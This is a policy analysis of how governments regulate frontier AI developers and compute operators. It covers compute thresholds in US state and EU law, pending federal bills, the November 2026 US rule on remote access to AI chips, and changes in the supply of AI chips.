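Lawmakers have made more progress regulating AI developers than cloud providers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, describes how the Trump administration shifted its focus from regulating AI risks to winning a race with China, while states kept passing their own AI laws.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Reaching that threshold takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, so the Norwegian cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass it in a month. A developer in California must comply if it offers its model in the EU, even if it trained the model elsewhere on chips that never entered Europe.

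California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws use revenue only to define "large" frontier developers, which have additional duties. California's threshold is $500 million a year. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, reports that SB 53 requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours.

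Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits will begin in 2028.

Of the three states, California has the strongest basis for jurisdiction over AI developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. New York and Illinois have to rely mainly on what companies do or sell within their borders. A developer could in principle withdraw from one state, but few would leave the New York market to avoid publishing a safety framework.

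Neither the EU Act nor SB 53 requires a cloud provider to check a developer's figures. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill with a similar duty, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have made operators of large clusters verify the identity and purpose of any customer renting enough compute to train a covered model.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals for frontier AI that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

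The FRONTIER Act, now led by Representative Lori Trahan, would impose the fewest requirements and set no binding federal safety standards. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July 2026 version, anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish information about it and report incidents. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, adds that this version would also require large developers to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. PRIA, a website that summarises legislation, lists penalties of up to $10 million and ten years in prison for violating an emergency order. Trahan has since revised the bill, so these details may have changed.

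The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. That practice has quickly become stricter. In mid-2026, Roll Call reported on an executive order for voluntary federal reviews of new models. By December, a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

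The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. They published an outline in November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious such input, so the government could cap a developer's training compute without involving chip vendors.

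Apart from the emergency powers, most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If the world's AI compute keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow almost sixfold in that time.

All three bills would need a constitutional basis. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) refers to AI in "interstate and foreign commerce", and the other two would presumably also rest on Congress's power to regulate such commerce. In practice, Congress could easily regulate the leading American developers because they are located in the United States.

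| Rule | Who carries the duty | Legal hook | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, cluster reports | Companies with very large clusters | Location in the United States | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Proposed KYC rule | American clouds and their foreign resellers | The American provider | Proposed in 2024, apparently never finalised |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Access to the European market | In force |
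| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Location or business in California | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Business in New York | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Business in Illinois | Takes effect in January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Frontier developers | Interstate and foreign commerce, probably for all three | Before Congress |

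### Should the law count operations or regulate companies?

Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. As chips get cheaper, more companies pass it, including small ones that can't afford the paperwork. New methods can also produce frontier models that fall below it. Ball says this happened with reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to further training after the main run.

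Better algorithms make the second problem worse. Ball estimates that efficiency improves by around 400 per cent a year. Even if that means only a fourfold gain, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 6 × 10²⁴ in two years, which is below even the European threshold.

He would regulate the company instead, including all its models, its research practices and its internal use of AI. The state laws partly do this by using revenue as well as compute. SB 53 also addresses his point about reasoning models, because it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10²⁶ operations. However, a revenue test could miss a well-funded laboratory that trains a frontier model but has almost no revenue because it has nothing to sell.

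Ball is also wary of a single government regulator because he thinks industries threatened by AI would lobby it to slow the technology down. He proposes that the government authorise private certifying bodies, which developers could choose to join. Those that joined would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. The SAFE AI Act takes nearly the opposite approach, placing government testers inside the companies and imposing liability for harm that models do to third parties without their developers intending it.

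A rule based on the company applies however many chip vendors there are, which is a clear advantage for a government worried about changes in the chip market. But the government still has to find the company, and the amount of compute the company uses remains one of the best ways to do that.

### When nobody checks the figures

The compute thresholds in these laws rely on developers' own reports. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to verify those reports or to detect a training run that a developer did not report.

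Cloud billing records would help regulators check how much compute a developer used, but they would not settle every case. Suppose a developer claims to have used 8 × 10²⁵ operations, just under California's limit of 10²⁶, and its cloud has billed it for 70 million H100-hours. The claim is correct if the chips ran at 32 per cent utilisation, but at 40 per cent the total would be 10²⁶. The regulator would need measurements of how busy the chips were. Billing records are much better at exposing large lies. If the same developer had reported 10²⁵ operations, it would have to explain why it had run its chips at 4 per cent of their rated speed.

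Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so there is often no outside cloud provider to report on the developer. Requiring Google's data centre division to report on Google DeepMind would create records that employees would have to falsify to hide a violation, but the reports would not come from an independent party.

Electricity suppliers could help verify how data centres are used. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 128 megawatts before cooling, and the supplier has a commercial reason to meter it accurately. Meter readings would show that a site had been busy for a month, but not whether it was training AI or running a climate simulation. According to Ansari, no published study has measured how often such a method would raise false alarms. Inspections, audits and whistleblowers would be needed to establish what the site was computing, so the whistleblower provisions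 in SB 53 are more important than they might seem in a law about safety frameworks.

### Clouds with a stake in their customers

Microsoft has close financial ties to OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have similar ties to Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit when the developer moves quickly. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into these partnerships in January 2024, although its concern was competition.

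A cloud with no investment in its customer has a conflict of interest too. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 70 million chip-hours is worth $140 million to the cloud. The Paypers reports that New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 1 per cent of that. New York would fine the developer, so the cloud would lose a customer if it reported a violation and would face no penalty if it ignored one. A duty on clouds would need its own penalties, set in proportion to the value of the contract.

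Heim and colleagues suggest licensing compute providers, as governments do with operators of other critical infrastructure, and making the licence depend on honest reporting. They also consider rules to keep clouds and their customers more independent of each other, if necessary through antitrust law. Licensing seems more practical. Frontier developers need so much capital and compute that close ties with a few large clouds are hard to avoid, and a hyperscaler would have little reason to risk its licence for one customer.

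A data centre operator that competes with its tenant instead has a strong incentive to report violations. Anthropic, for example, rents Colossus 1 from a company that develops a competing model. Such an operator also has a reason to look more closely at its tenant's work than any regulator would ask it to, so confidentiality rules matter most in these arrangements.

### Governments with no large operator in reach

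All the largest owners of AI chips are American companies, so a smaller country can't regulate them based on where they are headquartered. Its legal authority has to come from their access to its market or from any data centres on its soil.

The European Union has influence over AI developers because few could ignore a market of some 450 million people. Norway alone would have much less influence, and a developer might delay a product there rather than accept an expensive rule. A government has firmer control over what happens inside data centres on its territory, but customers can move their work to another country. Heim and colleagues expect some countries to offer light regulation to attract investment, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes. Countries building their own computing capacity, such as India, Japan and the United Kingdom, may also become less interested in common rules.

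Foreign governments may object when American cloud providers report on their citizens and companies to the US government. The European Court of Justice has twice struck down agreements on transferring personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Training records mostly concern companies, which have weaker privacy rights than individuals, but the commercial and strategic stakes are higher. Heim and colleagues propose that a cloud provider could report to the government of the customer's home country, which would then share agreed information with the United States. Amazon, for example, would report on a German customer to the German government, which would gain some oversight of an operator that it does not host.

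## Rules that reach operators through the chips they buy

Most governments can regulate a data centre only if it is on their soil or serves customers in their market. The United States can also regulate foreign operators through the chips they use, because its export law covers nearly all advanced AI chips wherever they are. It can therefore restrict whom a foreign operator may serve with those chips.

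The main example is the American interim final rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026. An interim final rule takes effect before the public has commented on it, and comments on this one are due by 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following a recent executive order. It covers AI chips above the export thresholds, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology.

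### How renting a chip came to need a licence

For years, the Bureau of Industry and Security did not treat renting out computing power as an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which the Bureau reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s could therefore rent thousands of them from a data centre in a third country.

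The new rule narrows that position. It controls what a chip is used for, not the cloud service itself. American export law covers transfers within a foreign country, which the regulations define as a change in an item's end use or end user, so a chip can be transferred without moving. If a data centre bought its chips to serve Norwegian customers and then rents them to a Chinese one, the end use has changed, and the Bureau can require a licence.

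### The rule applied to a cluster in Norway

The Norwegian cloud company in the earlier example has a Norwegian parent and 10,000 H100s on order. The exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips are for a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. A signed contract with a Chinese AI developer would clearly give the exporter that knowledge. If the exporter checks and finds nothing of the kind, it can ship the chips to Norway without a licence.

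Six months later, a Chinese company asks to rent 2,000 of the chips. The exporter has no part in this deal, so the Norwegian company has to apply to Washington itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security places this duty on the data centre's owner or operator, or on any other party making the transfer. Morrison Foerster explains that the duty applies whether or not the current holder took part in the original sale, so it would also cover someone who had bought the chips second-hand. Building the chips into a foreign product doesn't remove the duty. American export law often disregards US parts that make up a small share of such a product, but this control applies however small the share.

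The Bureau will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on some purchases. Under the January 2026 licensing policy, a Chinese company trying to buy H200s for its own data centre in Norway would face a presumption of denial.

The rule also covers "indirect" access, so the Norwegian company can't avoid it by knowingly renting to a Chinese customer through a reseller. Operators must investigate who owns and controls their customers. But the licence requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered, so a start-up that Chinese founders had moved to Singapore, with no parent company in China, would seem to fall outside it.

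This part of the rule applies regardless of where a data centre is located. The new control is aimed at data centres outside arms-embargoed countries that serve customers from those countries. Some press accounts got this wrong. For example, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) summarised the rule as restricting sales to data centres in arms-embargoed countries, but those sales already needed a licence.

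### What 12 million TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

The number is lower for faster chips:

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A chip just at the main export threshold | 4,800 | 2,500 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | About 570 |
| Nvidia B200 | About 40,000 | About 300 |

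About 95 servers would hold 760 H100s and draw roughly a megawatt before cooling. Epoch AI's central estimate is that OpenAI was using about 2,300 times as much compute at the end of 2025. Even SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five frontier developers in those estimates, was using more than 800 times as much.

A customer that stayed just below the limit could not train a frontier model quickly enough to be useful. At 40 per cent utilisation, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations and about a year to perform 10²⁵, the European threshold for systemic risk. They could repeat BLOOM's training in just over three weeks.

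The limit has to be far below the size of a frontier cluster because customers can divide their orders. To stay under a limit of 758 H100s, a Chinese developer that wanted 100,000 would have to split them among about 130 data centres, compared with three if the limit were 50,000. The low limit needn't create much paperwork, because few customers spend the roughly $13 million it would cost to rent 758 H100s for a year at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour.

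To make splitting harder, the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose the Norwegian company rents a Chinese customer 500 H100s in Oslo and another 500 in Bergen. If the two sites are linked in this way, the total is 15.8 million TPP and the company needs a licence.

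The rule is less clear about a customer that rents from two unrelated operators and links the chips itself. The sites might count as linked, but neither operator would see the total, and the rule requires knowledge. Developers have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across scattered sites, so this is possible for smaller models at least.

The rule is also unclear about whether an operator should add together the compute it supplies to all its Chinese customers. The rule's summary refers to compute supplied to "companies", while its background section refers to access for "an entity". A cautious operator would count all the customers together. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and how to aggregate compute as key issues for companies to raise in their comments.

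The threshold measures capacity, so an operator can easily check it using only the number of chips and their data sheets, without estimating how hard the customer ran them. But it ignores how long the chips are rented. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for one day exceeds the limit, although it performs only about 3.4 × 10²³ operations. A customer that rents 750 for a year performs about 27 times as many and stays within the limit.

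### Customers already on the machines

Data centres that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions".

That threat is strongest against an operator that plans to grow. If the world's compute keeps doubling every seven months, the share held by an operator that could buy no more chips would fall by three quarters in 14 months. An operator content to run its existing chips until they wear out has less to lose. The Bureau could still put it on the Entity List, but its chips would keep working.

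The treatment of existing services is also the part most open to legal challenge. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule contains "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of past deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. An operator that signed a contract for such use in 2024 could cite the Bureau's own opinions of 2009 and 2014. The Bureau has a stronger legal position on new transfers, because it has announced the condition in advance and the operator can decline the customer.

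The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see. The Bureau exempts them because it believes they don't pose the same threat to national security. Operators must meet reporting and due-diligence conditions to use the exemption, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

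The exemption could cover a great deal of compute, since recommendation and advertising systems occupy large parts of Google's and Meta's fleets, and Chinese internet companies run similar services. It is also hard to police, because the same H100s can rank videos or train a language model, and cloud providers normally can't inspect a customer's code. An operator could look for signs of a recommender, such as steady traffic to the internet, but a customer could run one on some of the rented chips and train on the rest. The conditions would have to give the operator some right to measure or audit the work.

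### Five countries and the advantage for American clouds

The second main part of the rule does depend on location. Exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even for a small shipment to a data centre with no Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these countries have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

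Buyers are exempt if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in the United States and the firm supplying or transferring the chips reports the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

Suppose Amazon and a Malaysian cloud company each want 5,000 H100s for sites near Kuala Lumpur. Amazon's supplier can ship the chips and report the shipment, while the Malaysian company's supplier has to apply for a licence, wait for a decision and may be refused. A customer that needs capacity by a certain date therefore has good reason to choose Amazon, even if the Malaysian company has never dealt with China. Amazon's exemption doesn't cover the worldwide control, so either company would need a licence to rent more than about 760 H100s to a Chinese firm.

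There is a security rationale for treating American and foreign operators differently. Amazon is subject to American law because of where it is, so the government can demand its records or prosecute its managers without relying on the chips. When an American cloud takes business from a Malaysian one, the work moves to an operator over which Washington has more legal power. This hurts local operators and governments that want a computing industry of their own. Nvidia's new compliance programme adds to the American operators' advantage by exempting them from its location software.

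The rule also puts pressure on governments. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. A small exporting economy might worry more about import restrictions than about losing some chips.

President Trump went further at a White House briefing on 20 November. According to EconoTimes, he said his administration was stopping companies from putting data centres abroad because China would end up with all of them. He promised "tremendous penalties" for those that did, but had not briefed his officials. The rule contains no such ban. It allows exports to most countries without a licence and requires one for exports to the five.

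### Two earlier versions of the idea

American officials had already used chip supply to influence foreign operators, first by offering easier access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened an existing programme for trusted foreign buyers to data centres in specified countries. An approved data centre could receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, it had to satisfy American officials about its security and its customers and let them inspect the site. An operator that declined could still have its suppliers apply for licences in the ordinary way.

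The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have split this programme into universal and national versions, and reserved universal approval for companies from the United States and close allies. The five-country exemption again favours American operators.

The January 2026 licensing policy instead made Nvidia responsible for how a Chinese buyer of H200s checks its customers and controls remote access. Nvidia can write these know-your-customer duties into the sales contract and refuse further orders if the buyer breaks them, but it cannot see who logs in to the buyer's data centre years after the sale.

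In November the Bureau gave the operator its own duty to apply for the licence. If the Norwegian company takes on a large Chinese customer, it must apply, whatever Nvidia knew when it sold the chips. This puts the duty on the firm with the customer records, but it also makes enforcement harder, because the Bureau must supervise companies around the world that may never have dealt with it before.

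### Where the hook stops

The rule would not cover a data centre filled with chips outside American jurisdiction, so it could rent any amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Huawei's chips are the obvious candidates. The United States claims jurisdiction over many of those too, but the claim has little effect in a country that ignores it.

There are not many such chips for now. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June, Feith (2026) cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. The institute estimated American production at the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, so Huawei's would be equivalent to about 70,000 to 140,000. That is small compared with the world's total, but enough for a frontier training cluster if one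 customer got most of it.

An operator with both kinds of chip could also serve Chinese customers on Huawei machines and everyone else on Nvidia's. The rule gives it a reason to do so, and gives Huawei a selling point outside China.

The rule leaves a much larger gap inside the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and its summary refers to "overseas data centers". If an American operator buys chips, runs them in Virginia and rents them to a Chinese company, the rule would not apply because the chips never cross a border. About 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States. The government could regulate those data centres because they are on American soil, but the Commerce Department apparently never finished the rule that would have made American clouds identify their foreign customers. EconoTimes reports that senators wrote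 to the department on 12 November to urge action on remote access, smuggling and the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

### Objections from Beijing and doubts in Washington

China objected the day after the Bureau released the rule. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accused the United States of economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction". In Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry said the rule departs from an understanding between the two countries' leaders and disrupts the semiconductor supply chain. The ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persists.

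"Long-arm jurisdiction" fairly describes the legal method, whatever one thinks of its purpose, because a contract between a Norwegian operator and a Chinese customer for work in Norway now needs American permission. The usual defence, that the operator chose to buy chips that came with American conditions, is sound for future purchases but weak for chips bought before the condition existed. China's complaint about lost access is a little inconsistent, because the Chinese government has discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips they were allowed to have.

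The Bureau of Industry and Security defends the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, makes the same case in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), calling the rule an important step in keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands". The argument is consistent, because stopping a Chinese developer from buying 10,000 H100s achieves little if the developer can use the same chips over a network.

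According to the Bureau's press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This doesn't make the rule invalid, but the Bureau will have to interpret the threshold, review the licences and answer the public comments for a rule it did not write.

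### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a more direct approach in the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the chip controls. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the bill would let the Bureau regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export, re-export and transfer. The Bureau could license access and penalise violations, and would no longer need to find a shipment or a change in a chip's end use before acting.

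| Measure | Who carries the duty | Legal hook | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated data centres (2024) | Operators that apply for approval | Origin of the chips | Security and customer information in return for easier supply |
| Licences for China (January 2026) | The exporter | Export from the United States | Promises that the buyer will check customers and control remote users |
| Remote access rule (November 2026) | The exporter at the sale, usually the operator afterwards | Origin of the chips | A licence to provide more than 12 million TPP to covered companies |
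| Remote Access Security Act | Probably whoever provides the access | Control over the item accessed | Whatever the Bureau specifies under its new power |

The Act would give the Bureau clearer authority over remote users, which would help it answer operators that rely on the old opinions. Because it would not require an accompanying export, the Act could probably also cover a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia. But it would apply only to items under American export control, so, like the November rule, it would not cover a data centre running chips that the United States could not control.

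The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. In late June, FDD Action, an advocacy group that favours tighter controls, was still making the case for the House and Senate versions in its endorsement, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). There is no sign that the bill has become law since.

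## If chip suppliers multiply and operators stay few

Most American rules on AI compute rely on a market in which a few vendors, one foundry and a handful of American toolmakers supply nearly everyone. That market could become more crowded in four ways:

- More companies could design AI chips and have TSMC make them.
- Data centre operators could design chips for themselves.
- Another country could build a full supply chain of its own, as China is trying to do.
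- A new computing technology could displace today's digital chips.

The table shows how each change would affect the main kinds of rule if a few large operators still ran most of the chips. A hybrid rule binds the operator because of the chips it uses, as the American rule on remote access does.

| Rule | More designers using TSMC | Operators' own chips | A separate Chinese supply chain | A new computing technology |
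|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance thresholds | Still work, with more exporters to supervise | Work for chips that cross a border | Have little effect in China | May misjudge the chips |
| Foundry rules | Still work, with more designers to check | Still work | Fail at Chinese foundries | Fail if other factories make the chips |
| On-chip mechanisms | Need a version for each vendor | Leave operators checking themselves | Depend on Beijing | Need a new design |
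| Operator duties | Still work | Still work, but operators rate their own chips | Work for the government that hosts the operator | Apply, but may need a new measure |
| Hybrid rules | Still work | Work abroad | Fail where Washington can't enforce its claim to the chips | Depend on how and where the chips are made |

### New designers at the same foundry

A company that wants its own AI chip usually pays a specialist to turn the idea into a design that a factory can make. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that two American firms, Broadcom and Marvell, have about 95 per cent of this business. The survey cites a projection that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8 per cent of AI server shipments in 2026. It also forecasts that shipments of custom chips will grow by 44.6 per cent, nearly three times as fast as shipments of GPUs sold on the open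 market.

Entering the AI chip market is still hard. Tesla disbanded the team behind its Dojo training chip, Intel cut its shipment targets for Gaudi 3 by more than 30 per cent in 2024, and Microsoft's first Maia chip never ran production AI services at scale. Serious designers are likely to remain few enough for a regulator to know them all.

Performance thresholds cover the new designs without any change in the law. The rated speeds below come from Tom's Hardware and, for Huawei, from Epoch AI:

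| Chip | Designer | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v7 | Google | 4,614 | About 36,900 | 2.3 |
| Trainium3 | Amazon | 2,517 | About 20,100 | 1.3 |
| Maia 200 | Microsoft | 5,000 | About 40,000 | 2.5 |
| MTIA 400 | Meta | 6,000 | About 72,000 | 3.0 |
| Ascend 950 | Huawei | 1,000 | About 8,000 | 0.5 |

All five are well above the main export threshold of 4,800. Trainium3 fits within the limits for case-by-case review of sales to China, because its TPP is just under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is 4,900 gigabytes per second. If Amazon wanted to sell the chip there, it could ask for the same treatment as Nvidia gets for the H200, although Trainium3's rated performance is about 27 per cent higher.

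TSMC remains the best place to monitor this market. It has allocated about 60 per cent of its advanced packaging capacity to Nvidia, 15 per cent to Broadcom and 11 per cent to AMD, according to Tom's Hardware. Packaging limits output more than silicon production does, according to the site. A government that could see TSMC's packaging bookings would learn about a rising vendor before that vendor's chips reached a data centre.

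More designers mean more cases to check. Broadcom's confirmed customers include ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Broadcom is an approved designer under the foundry rule, so TSMC can rely on its statement of a chip's performance. Much of the responsibility for classifying a ByteDance chip correctly would therefore fall on Broadcom. Chip manufacturing may also become less concentrated. Samsung has a $16.5 billion deal to make Tesla's AI6 chip.

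Growth in the number of chip designers hinders on-chip mechanisms most, because each architecture needs its own version. Broadcom and Marvell could reduce the work if a government asked them to build a common security component into all their customers' chips.

Little would change legally for operators. Oracle planned to deploy 50,000 of AMD's MI450 chips starting in the third quarter of 2026, according to CIO Dive. Its duties to customers and regulators would be the same if it had bought Nvidia chips instead.

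### Operators that design their own chips

In October 2025, about 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium chips were running for Anthropic at a site in Indiana, and by December Amazon had deployed more than a million in total. Amazon has also agreed to supply OpenAI with two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Microsoft uses its Maia 200 chip to run OpenAI's models. Meta uses its own chips mainly to run finished models and still buys Nvidia's for training.

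Like Google's TPUs, a Trainium chip that Amazon installs in its own American data centre is neither sold nor exported, so rules on sales and exports don't apply to it. The foundry rule still applies because TSMC manufactures the chip, and Amazon must still obey any law on cloud computing. If Amazon sent the chip to its own site in Malaysia, American export law would cover it, including the limit of 12 million TPP on serving Chinese customers. About 600 Trainium3s would reach that limit.

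A regulator would find it difficult to track a developer's compute through vendors if the developer uses many kinds of chip. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic*, lists OpenAI's suppliers as Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Cerebras and Broadcom (which makes OpenAI's own chip), and says OpenAI now plans to buy from Google as well. To work out OpenAI's total compute from sales records, a regulator would have to combine figures from all six suppliers and then find out which clouds had passed the chips on to OpenAI. It could instead require OpenAI to report the total, and check it against the clouds' bills.

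### Google becomes a chip vendor

Google kept its TPUs in its own data centres for years, but they are becoming an ordinary product. In July, Ghoshal (2026) reported in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that Google had begun selling them that year for customers' own sites. Google still keeps most of them for itself. Oracle announced in October that it would rent out TPUs from 2027, which will make it the first major cloud provider outside Google to do so. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

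Anthropic has made the largest disclosed commitment. Its filing for a stock market listing includes $161.2 billion of five-year leases on TPU systems through Broadcom. Parekh puts its TPU-related commitments at roughly $400 billion, about half of all its compute commitments. The $400 billion is a high estimate because it includes the whole of a Google Cloud contract that may be only partly for TPUs, as well as future spending that Anthropic has only estimated.

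These sales mean that vendor-side rules can cover more of Google's chips. If Google sells TPUs to a company in Norway, it has to ask the same questions about the buyer as Nvidia would. A law on "sales" might not cover leases. But leases could also give governments more control, because a company that leases out a chip still owns it and can write conditions into the contract for the whole five years.

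Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, says the company sells "much more than just a chip", including compilers and system software (quoted in Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Regular updates to that software would give Google a practical way to add location checks or usage reports.

But some of the buyers are Google's competitors. Meta now uses TPUs to serve AI models in production, according to *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* (Tom's Hardware). If Google held the keys to a meter inside those chips, it could learn how much compute a rival was using and perhaps when the rival was training a new model. A regulator or an independent body would have to hold the keys instead.

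Switching chips is also becoming easier, as Meta's use of TPUs shows. Meta's developers use PyTorch, a popular framework for building AI models, while TPUs long relied on Google's own framework, JAX. New versions of two widely used programs for serving models let most PyTorch models run on TPUs without being rewritten. As this software improves, an operator that dislikes one vendor's monitoring can more easily buy from another, so on-chip rules need to cover all the major vendors at once.

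### China's second supply chain

Epoch AI found in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia within the past year as the leading source of AI compute in China, measured by rated speed. Huawei gained partly because official Nvidia exports had paused after the United States tightened its controls on the H20.

Huawei's output is still small by world standards. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 per cent of the 23 million H100 equivalents it expects from Nvidia, and no more than 6 per cent even with the high estimate for Huawei and the low one for Nvidia. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei is around twice the upper end of the Institute for Progress estimate that Feith gave the Senate in June, so forecasts of Chinese production remain uncertain.

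Nor is the supply chain fully Chinese. High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck, and Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 depends on several ways around it:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
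| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of the chips therefore need foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, also fits only half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

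Other Chinese companies are adding to the supply. Cambricon plans to triple its output to 500,000 chips, and Alibaba has a chip business called T-Head. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports that another designer, Iluvatar CoreX, has published results in which its Tiangai 300 beats the H200 on selected measures. Results on benchmarks chosen by the vendor are weak evidence of general performance, but they suggest that China will have several suppliers.

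Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of 81,000 H100e, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on the roofs, worked out how much heat the units could remove and matched the result to the chips Huawei had available. Their estimate is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest AI data centre. They found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

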